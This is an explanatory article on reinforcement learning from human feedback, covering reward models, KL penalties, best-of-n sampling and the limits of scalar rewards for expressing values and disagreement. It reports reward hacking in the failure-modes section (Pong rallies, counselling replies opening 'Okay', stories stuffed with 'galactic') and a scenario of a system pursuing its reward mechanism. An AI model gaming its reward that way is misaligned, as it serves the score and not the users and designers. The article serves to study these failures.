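# Reward misgeneralisation and reward hacking when one reward model stands in for human values

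## How human judgements become a reward that a system is trained on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number for each result from a reward function, and adjusts itself to make that number larger. The system being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions or responses, is called the policy. A programmer can write a reward function for a thermostat, such as one point for every minute the room stays near 70°F, but nobody knows how to write one for a clear explanation or a tactful reply. RLHF instead uses a reward model, a neural network that engineers fit to human judgements, as the reward function.

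Training increases the reward model's score, which is only a substitute for what designers and users want. Researchers call the score the "proxy reward" and the goal it stands in for the "true reward", assuming for the sake of analysis that a number could express that goal.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed learning an objective from comparisons between behaviours. The modern version dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent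 scores. A network trained to predict the answers then supplied the reward. From 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright, a task for which it was unclear how to write a reward function. OpenAI and other laboratories soon applied the method to language models, and when OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model using RLHF.

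### Collecting comparisons

Engineers start with a language model that can already answer questions, give it a prompt and sample two responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give the next day. Response A warmly acknowledges the stress, suggests doing one quick practice run and choosing one or two main points, and then recommends rest. Response B bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and "stop overthinking it".

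A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. In the basic recipe, the dataset entry records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It omits how strongly the labeller preferred the chosen response, why they preferred it, and whether they had any relevant experience. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage and about 31,000 more to train the policy afterwards.

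### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its input is a prompt together with one response, and its output is a score, r. To get from scores to choices, engineers need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

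If response A scores 3 and response B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 judgements in 100 should favour A. A gap of 2 gives about 88 in 100, and a gap of zero gives an even split. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

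Training runs this calculation backwards, from choices to scores. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If many people judge this pair and 73% choose A, the total loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.73/0.27), which is almost exactly 1.

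The size of a gap in reward therefore reflects how often people choose one response over the other, and only indirectly how much they care. The gap is large when nearly everyone finds one response slightly better, and small when a bare majority strongly prefers it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists the lack of precise information about preference intensity among the limits of comparison data.

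The formula also depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 103 and 102 fit the data exactly as well as 3 and 2, so a score has no meaning on its own. Christiano and colleagues therefore had to rescale their rewards to an average of zero before using them. With language models, the two responses being compared normally answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, advice on stage fright that scores 5 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 3.

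### Training the policy

In the last step, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each response gets one score for the whole text. The score doesn't depend on what the user does next or on results such as whether a presentation the user wanted help with goes well.

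Without any restraint, this optimisation tends to leave ordinary language behind: Casper and colleagues report that such models often learn to output nonsensical text. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take a response from the trained policy, divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, and take the natural logarithm. The average of that figure over the trained policy's responses is the KL divergence, in units called nats. It is zero if nothing has changed. A policy that dropped half of its former output, by probability, and kept the rest in the same proportions would have moved log 2,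 or 0.69 nats. The penalty bites hardest when the policy takes up responses that the starting policy would almost never have given.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution to this trade-off in its set-up. The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, equally likely at the start, and their rewards differ by 1.

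| β | How often the ideal policy gives A | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.69 |

At β = 1 the policy happens to reproduce the split among labellers. At β = 0.1 it gives the warm reply almost every time, even though more than a quarter of labellers preferred the blunt one. A weak penalty exaggerates a moderate majority in this way even when the reward model has fitted the comparisons perfectly.

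Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It solves the same optimisation problem with a simpler procedure and keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model that requires no further training. The starting policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, the chosen response will score higher than one new response from the same policy n times out of n + 1, since each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score.

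Best-of-n also moves the output away from the starting policy, and the standard formula for the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. If u is the share of the starting policy's output that scores below a given response, choosing the best of n draws multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The formula gives the average logarithm of this factor. The distance is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so even heavy selection moves the output only modestly.

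Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample fits the case of A and B, where B is selected only if all n draws produce it. In that case the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The two agree closely when each response is so rare that the same one is unlikely to be drawn twice, which roughly holds for long free text but not for yes-or-no answers. Because KL divergence applies to both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, experimenters can plot them on one axis, although Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically reaches much larger divergences.

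### Four different ways to fail

A policy trained this way can behave badly for several reasons. Their names sound alike, and people often mix them up.

Reward misspecification is a fault in the form of the reward, or in the assumed model of how people judge. For example, some nervous speakers want a warm reply and others want a blunt one. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response must rank the two replies in the same order for everybody, however many comparisons it is trained on. Casper and colleagues call the standard approach doubly misspecified. A reward function represents one person's values badly because they depend on circumstances and change over time, and no single function can represent a society whose members disagree.

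In reward misgeneralisation, the reward model fits its training comparisons but scores new behaviour by the wrong features. This can happen even when the model's form is adequate and every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues observed it in the video game Pong, in a variant of their experiment that gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training. A program produced the labels from the real game score, so they contained no human error. The fitted reward still captured only part of the real one, because the policy reached situations that the early clips had not covered. Sometimes the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

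Those endless rallies are also a case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward, or that harm it. A misgeneralised or misspecified reward model can allow this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models, one trained to reply as a clinical counsellor and the other to write short stories. When a preference-based reward model was the only guide, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, but as Baldo and colleagues point out, such a pattern becomes a problem when it spreads to most responses because it scores well.

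In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the policy still learns the wrong goal. For example, if every anxious user in the training prompts has a minor worry, reassurance is the best reply and correctly earns the top score. The policy might learn to help people or only to reassure them, and nothing in training distinguishes the two. If it learns only to reassure, it might reassure a user who reports chest pains. A correct reward function would give that reply a very low score, whereas in reward hacking the bad reply scores highly. Casper and colleagues cite a more worrying scenario from Shah and colleagues, in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the mechanism that gives out the reward instead of its intended task.

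All four of these failures appear in the catalogue of problems that Casper and colleagues compiled in 2023, when RLHF was the main method for preparing language models for release. They grouped the problems by whether they arise in human feedback, the reward model or the policy, with a short further group for problems of training the reward model and policy together. They also marked each problem as tractable or fundamental, where overcoming a fundamental problem would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Labellers' careless slips are tractable by this standard, while people's inability to evaluate very difficult work is fundamental, as are the four failures above. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. The catalogue is best read as a description of RLHF as people practised it in 2023, because developers have since stopped using a learned reward for some tasks,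 the kind of change that the label "fundamental" implied.

### Where learned reward models stand in 2026

Developers now use different rewards depending on whether a program can check the answer. Baldo and colleagues describe verifiable rewards as the standard for mathematics and code. The policy earns a point if its final answer matches the known one or its code passes a set of tests. Training can continue for much longer on these rewards than on a preference model. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model mostly this way, then added a final stage that combined checkable problems with preference reward models for general requests. Lambert therefore treats RLHF as one part of a longer process, in which it mostly governs style and subtler preferences that are hard to measure.

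Counselling, creative writing and most everyday advice have no answer key. For such tasks, some developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often specific to one prompt, that an AI judge checks one by one. If a prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture and period. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its author thought to write down. They argue for keeping preference models because these can capture qualities that are hard to list.

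The preferences increasingly come from AI models. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, and one from an AI model less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while AI comparisons are consistent but more biased, so an AI judge's errors recur throughout the data.

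## What a single number can and cannot express about values

A reward model condenses comparisons, whether made by people or AI models, into one number for each response. Even if the comparisons were perfect and the labellers never disagreed, it would still be unclear whether one number can express what those labellers value.

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out the reward hypothesis, an optimistic view that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, or scalar, received over time. "Expected" here means averaged over chance. The hypothesis covers both a robot rewarded every second and a chatbot scored once at the end of its reply.

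The order in which a reward function ranks outcomes matters more than the numbers it assigns them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and treats two reward functions as having the same meaning if they rank outcomes in the same order. A reward function therefore expresses a goal if it ranks behaviour as the goal does. If no assignment of numbers gives that ranking, reward cannot express the goal.

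### When the reward hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences make the hypothesis true. They described a goal as preferences between histories (complete records of what an agent observed and did) and between gambles on histories. They proved that a reward function can reproduce these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

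Completeness requires that a person comparing any two options judge one better or both equally good. Being equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this requirement. Preferences are incomplete when someone cannot say whether justice matters more than mercy but would not call them equal either.

Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. No scores can fit this cycle, because each preference requires a positive difference in score, but the three differences must add up to zero, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out.

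Under the independence axiom, anyone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate, since the chocolate is the same in both. People often break this axiom when money is at stake. Many would take a sure $1 million over a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options include an 89% chance of $1 million. If that is removed from each, many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite this pattern, known as the Allais paradox, as a sign that the axiom excludes some risk-sensitive goals.

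Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person who would refuse to accept any chance of a death in return for a shorter commute violates continuity.

Bowling and colleagues added the last axiom, temporal indifference. Putting the same first step before two histories may shrink the gap in value between them but must not reverse it. The value of a step t followed by a history h must equal r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step, u(h) is the value of the history, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Promises break this axiom. If you promised this morning to stay in tonight, staying in is better than going out, but the order reverses if you promised to go out. The formula can't represent this, because the gap in value between the two evenings is the same after either promise, and multiplying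 it by a discount factor that is never negative can't make it positive in one case and negative in the other.

Temporal indifference is necessary only if the reward has to depend on the latest step alone. Researchers call such a reward Markov, and most of reinforcement learning assumes it. If the reward can depend on the whole history, the other four axioms are enough. The reward after each step is then the change in the value of the history so far. This requires remembering the complete history, and Bowling and colleagues warn that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward.

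### Tasks that a step-by-step reward cannot express

A Markov reward cannot express some very small tasks. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent should choose a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might go back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. It should press red in one room and blue in the other, but it doesn't matter which room gets which colour.

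Let a and b be the total rewards the robot collects over time from pressing red and blue, respectively, in the first room, and let c and d be the corresponding totals in the second room. The two good policies earn a + d and b + c. The two bad policies, which press the same colour in both rooms, earn a + c and b + d. Each pair of policies earns a + b + c + d in total, so the good policies cannot both earn more than the bad ones.

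An editor may accept either British or American spelling but not a mixture. A reward that scored each word independently could not express that preference for consistency.

Tasks that no reward can express are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward could make exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

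A simple fix for the button problem is to record in the robot's state which button it pressed last, then reward it for pressing the other one. A chatbot's reward model already has this kind of history, since it processes the whole response before scoring it. The limit therefore applies mainly to agents that receive rewards step by step, and to anything that happened before the text the reward model receives.

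### A minimum of honesty, then as much kindness as possible

More memory does not help with every goal. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied goals that combine several values, each with its own reward function. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule that ranks policies by the expected amount of each value only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Such a sum might, for example, give a fixed number of points for each unit of honesty and another for each unit of kindness.

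The proof uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected honesty is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the honesty of that action in that state. The same calculation gives its expected kindness and its expected total for any single reward. If one policy's frequencies are halfway between those of two others, then its expected honesty, kindness and reward are also halfway between theirs. So if the expected reward depends only on expected honesty and kindness, it must change linearly with them, which makes it a weighted sum of the two.

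Suppose we score honesty and kindness out of 10 and use the rule "keep honesty at 6 or above, then be as kind as possible". A user asks for comments on a speech and later on a job application, and the assistant has two possible replies to each request.

| Request | Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Reassuring | 5 | 9 | |
| Speech | Frank | 6 | 4 | ✓ |
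| Job application | Blunt | 9 | 5 | |
| Job application | Tactful | 7 | 8 | ✓ |

Suppose a reward model counts each point of kindness once and each point of honesty w times. In one request, the frank reply is better. It has 6 points for honesty and 4 for kindness, while the tactful reply has 5 and 9, so the frank reply scores higher only if w is above 5. In another request, the tactful reply is better. It has 7 points for honesty and 8 for kindness, while the frank reply has 9 and 5, so the tactful reply scores higher only if w is below 1.5. No fixed weight gets both right. A high weight makes the assistant needlessly blunt when the tactful reply is already honest enough, and a low weight lets it distort the truth.

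Skalse and Abate prove in general that no Markov reward reproduces the rule for policies, except in trivial cases where every policy meets the minimum, no policy exceeds it, or the two values rank all policies identically.

A reward does not have to be a weighted sum, though. The score could equal kindness when honesty is at least 6, and honesty minus 100 otherwise. The frank reply then scores 4 and the reassuring one −95, while the tactful reply scores 8 and the blunt one 5. A reward model is a neural network and could in principle learn this function. The example rules out fixed weights, but one number can still express a minimum that applies to each reply.

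A score for individual replies cannot express a minimum on average honesty. Suppose a policy's average honesty must be at least 6, and the kinder of two policies that meet this minimum is better. One policy always gives frank replies, with honesty 6 and kindness 4, and another always gives reassuring replies, with honesty 5 and kindness 9. The first is better because only it meets the minimum. If both policies switch to blunt replies, with honesty 9 and kindness 5, in half of their conversations, the first averages 7.5 for honesty and 4.5 for kindness, and the second averages 7 for both. Both now meet the minimum, so the second is better. The same change to both policies has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom, so no score for individual replies can represent it.

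Bowling and colleagues make the same argument with payoffs from a two-move game. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies it to biological drives that set a minimum to reach instead of a quantity to maximise.

Few people would want an assistant to make up for lies in some replies with honesty in others, so a minimum level of honesty for every reply is a more natural rule than an average. Other goals concern averages. A developer might want an assistant to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests and, within that limit, to be as cautious as possible. Engineers can adjust a penalty for refusals until the rate is right, but the penalty needed will usually change with the mix of requests.

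The word "never" is also hard to express in a score when the assistant is unsure of its facts. In the scoring rule above, falling below the minimum lowers the score by roughly 100 points, so a 1% chance of doing so lowers the expected score by about one point. The rule therefore favours taking that risk for a reply that scores two points higher on kindness. With any finite penalty, a large enough gain can justify some risk of breaking the rule, as continuity requires. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an assistant that refused any risk of saying something false could hardly say anything.

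### Risk and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate found similar limits on expressing caution. An agent that maximises expected reward will give up a certain 5 points for an even chance of 11 points or nothing, because the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe a more cautious person by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate proved that, with the discount factors engineers normally use, no Markov reward can reproduce this caution in general. If two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of events identically, the totals under one are the totals under the other, rescaled and shifted, and rescaling and shifting cannot produce a curve. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already gained, but a Markov reward does not depend on past gains.

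They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where different paths never meet again and a reward can express any function of the total reward. Text generation has this shape because each new word extends a different text. The score arrives at the end, so a reward model can build caution into its scores for single responses. When an agent collects rewards over a long task, the reward can build in caution only if the agent's state includes a running total.

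Modal goals, which concern what is possible as well as what happens, are harder to express as a reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to where it started, even if it never does. They proved that some ordinary reward function ranks policies correctly in any one known environment, but that no ordinary reward function does so in every environment unless the part about possibility makes no real difference. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a computer and should keep every change reversible. Deleting a file is acceptable only if a backup exists. A fixed penalty for deletion will be wrong either on machines with backups or on machines without them, unless the reward function also receives information about backups and everything else that makes an action reversible.

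Skalse and Abate's results on combined values and modal goals concern the ranking of every policy, while their result on risk concerns the total reward for every possible sequence of events. If designers only want one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward will achieve this. Skalse and Abate consider this standard too weak, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

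### Values without a common measure

Clever scoring rules and better memory do not address completeness. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, but that does not make them equal. If they were equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly more useful role in the war, would make it the better choice, yet the student would presumably still be torn. Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equal.

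Values that differ in kind do not always produce hard choices. As Wang points out, nobody struggles to choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. But hard choices can be common and ordinary. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It also cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

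Philosophers disagree about what makes these choices hard. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, there are no correct weights to discover. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field think the student's choice is hard in itself. A minority, the epistemicists, think one option is better or the two are equal, and people do not know which. If the minority is right, a complete ranking exists and the difficulty is in finding it.

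A reward model trained on forced choices erases the distinction. A labeller who must pick one of two incommensurable replies may pick at random, and if many labellers do so, the two replies receive equal scores. If a slight improvement to one reply then raises its score by 0.5, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of β = 0.1, starting from an even split, gives that reply more than 99% of the time, even though the people whose choices trained the reward model would still be torn. This is harmless for a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona as a holiday destination, since either is fine. But someone facing a decision like the student's may want to know that the choice is hard and deliberate about it, and the score doesn't show that difficulty.

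### Reasons that a ranking leaves out

Even a complete ranking records only what people prefer, not why. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, note that a preference ordering cannot record that someone values honesty because it enables trust. Imagine two labellers who choose the more honest reply in every comparison. One thinks that lies destroy trust when they come to light, and the other thinks that people need the truth to run their own lives. Their comparisons are identical, but they may disagree about whether to tell a comforting lie to a dying patient who asks about a prognosis and will never discover the lie.

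Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as helpfulness and honesty, then weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, in a way that depends on context, and finally decides. Judging helpfulness is itself complex, because it requires working out what someone is trying to do and whether an action contributes to it. A system that learns only the final decision has little information to guide it when circumstances change how the standards should combine.

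The objection is weaker against modern reward models than against a bare list of preferences. These models start out as language models, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may roughly capture the meaning of many evaluative words. A reward model could therefore compute something close to honesty or helpfulness before producing its score. However, training on comparisons doesn't require it to do so, and the policy receives only the final number.

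### Whether scalar reward is enough

The best-known defence of scalar reward is *Reward is enough* (2021) by Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton. They propose that intelligence and its abilities arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff about their location to deter thieves. The game-playing program AlphaZero received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet discovered new openings in Go. Silver and colleagues add that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

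Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older claim that rewards can represent every goal. They suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. If so, a system's abilities are poor evidence that its reward expresses the right values. Their argument supports using a scalar reward to make systems capable much more than it supports using one to express what people want.

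In reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) grants that one number may be enough for learning, knowledge and imitation, but objects that weighted sums can never select certain balanced compromises. Suppose one response scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme responses beats the balanced one. Scoring each response by the lower of its two numbers would select the balanced one, so here too a more flexible scalar solves the problem for single responses.

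Vamplew and colleagues prefer vector rewards, which keep a separate score for each value. Vectors can express more goals than scalars, but Bowling and colleagues point out that the additional goals all violate at least one of their axioms. The dispute therefore depends on whether a reasonable goal must satisfy the axioms. There is a strong case for requiring transitivity, since it is hard to see how anyone could pursue a circular goal. The case for completeness is much weaker if Sartre's student was not making a mistake by leaving his options unranked.

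Letting the reward depend on the whole history goes further than Silver and colleagues' argument. Such a reward can represent promises, consistency and caution about a running total. It still can't represent incommensurable options or a minimum that applies to an average, because these violate completeness, independence or continuity. It is also harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A taste for apples could explain this, but so could a reward that gives one point to exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing to any other. Observing the purchases isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the second is useless for predicting what the person will want tomorrow.

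The most practical reply is that any agent has to act, and acting settles the trade-off. Spizzirri, a critic of fixed rewards, concedes most of this. Keeping several objectives separate in a vector reward only postpones the trade-off, because the system must still choose by weighting the objectives implicitly, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking a person.

Postponing the choice of trade-off can still be worthwhile, because it affects who decides and whether they know they are deciding. Wang describes a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States, where wider sharing helps the sickest patients but means transporting organs further. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules and plotted their effects on deaths, regional fairness and transport distance. Each rule produced a single ranking of patients, just as a scalar reward would, but the researchers left the choice between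 rules to policymakers. In RLHF, the corresponding trade-off emerges from many separate comparisons, and nobody has to approve it.

Wang also suggests that an AI system could detect hard choices by using several scalar rewards with slightly different weights and forming a preference only when they all agree. Suppose one reply scores 8 for honesty and 5 for kindness, and another scores 6 and 7. If a point of honesty counts 0.8 times as much as a point of kindness, the second reply wins by 11.8 to 11.4. If it counts 1.2 times as much, the first wins by 14.6 to 14.2. The rewards still disagree after 0.1 is added to the first reply's kindness, so the system passes the small improvement test that a single score fails. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and need more resources than a single reward. It also would not suit every task, since a self-driving car that handed each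 hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous.

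## What is lost when the reward model cannot see the context

These limits would remain even if one person with settled values made every comparison. In practice, many people make the comparisons, in different circumstances and for different reasons, while the reward model receives only a prompt and a response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input.

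Sometimes the hidden context is a fact about the situation. A student may prefer a one-page summary the night before an exam but a full study plan a month earlier. If the prompt doesn't mention how soon the exam is, the reward model gives each reply the same score on both occasions.

The labelling instructions can also be hidden context. In about half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the rest they chose the less harmful one. Labellers could choose a clear guide to picking locks under the first instruction and reject it under the second, but a reward model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the instruction.

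Engineers nearly always pool comparisons from many labellers, which makes each labeller's identity hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a person's momentary errors as hidden context, since these change the answer without appearing in the data.

### How a reward model settles disagreements

Hidden context can change which of two responses is preferred, but the reward model still has to give each response one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it then ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance that a response beats another one. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

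The result holds because the loss is lowest when each response's average win rate, as predicted from the scores, equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often overall must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

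Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else. Suppose the replies have these values:

| Users | Share | Aid information | Other content |
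|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 2 | 0.8 |

On average, the aid information is worth more than twice as much as the other reply. But if all users pick the reply that is worth more to them, 80% of comparisons go against the aid information, and the fitted reward scores it lower by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Starting from an even split, the ideal policy with a KL penalty of β = 1 would give the aid information 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would do so about once in a million replies.

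If the low-income students valued the information at 1 instead of 10, the comparisons would be the same, but the information would average 0.2 and the other content 0.8, so the other content would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that every method of turning such comparisons into scores ranks average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data.

Noise in people's choices helps a little. If each user followed the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always picking the better reply, high-income users would choose the aid information 27% of the time. It would win 42% of all comparisons, and the gap in reward would shrink from 1.39 to 0.34. If the high-income users' preference were also half as strong, the aid information would win just over half of all comparisons. But raising its value to low-income students from 10 to 100 would make almost no difference, because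 they already choose it nearly every time.

Borda count also makes the ranking of two replies depend on what else is in the dataset. Suppose reply A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. A majority prefers A to each of the others, and A may have the highest average utility too. Yet A's average win rate is 57.5% and B's is 67.5%, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C in the data, A would come first. A labeller who wants A to outrank B therefore has a reason to lie and choose C over B, even if they think C is worse.

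Borda count does have merits. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the reward model still ranks responses by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response independently. They also point out that giving full weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, since a small group with extreme wishes could outweigh everyone else. Borda count ignores the strength of all preferences, including a low-income student's need for financial aid and a fanatic's desire for propaganda.

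### When the majority's preferences go in a circle

Judges often disagree. Casper and colleagues list agreement rates of 63% to 77% from early RLHF studies, either between labellers or between labellers and researchers, compared with 50% by chance. If every comparison split people in the same proportion, those rates would correspond to majorities of about 75% to 87%. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes and some from people wanting different things.

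Suppose three people rank a brief, a detailed and a funny reply to the same question:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Brief | Detailed | Funny |
| Ben | Detailed | Funny | Brief |
| Cara | Funny | Brief | Detailed |

Ann, Ben and Cara each rank the three replies consistently, but their pooled votes form a circle. Two of them prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to funny, and two prefer funny to brief. No set of scores can reproduce this circle. A Bradley–Terry model can do no better than give all three replies the same score, which predicts an even split in every comparison.

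A model can represent such a circle if its output depends on both responses. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

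In training, the policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. The policy's reward is the estimated chance that people prefer its response. In the version that worked best, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy.

Now suppose that 36% of a large population share Ann's ranking, 32% share Ben's and 32% share Cara's. The brief reply has an average win rate of 52%, against 50% for the detailed reply and 48% for the funny one. Without a KL penalty, the two methods lead to very different policies:

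| Reply | People who like it best | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 36% | 100% | 36% |
| Detailed | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Funny | 32% | 0% | 36% |

Munos and colleagues work through an example with a similar population and argue that the mixture suits its diversity better. The mixture also changes gradually as the population changes, whereas RLHF can switch from always giving one reply to always giving another.

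Nash learning mixes replies here only because the preferences form a cycle. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that if a bare majority prefers one of two replies, both RLHF and Nash learning give that reply every time. They propose giving each reply with a probability that is at least a guaranteed fraction of the share of people who like it best.

Nobody has asked people for their favourites, but a reply's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate, because everyone who likes it best chooses it over every rival. In the population above, those limits are 36%, 32% and 32%. They add up to exactly 100%, so each reply's share must equal its limit. Usually the limits leave a range of possible shares.

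Giving each answer in proportion to the share of labellers who prefer it suits questions of taste, but works much less well for questions of fact. Few people would want an assistant to give a false answer in 10% of conversations because 10% of labellers preferred it.

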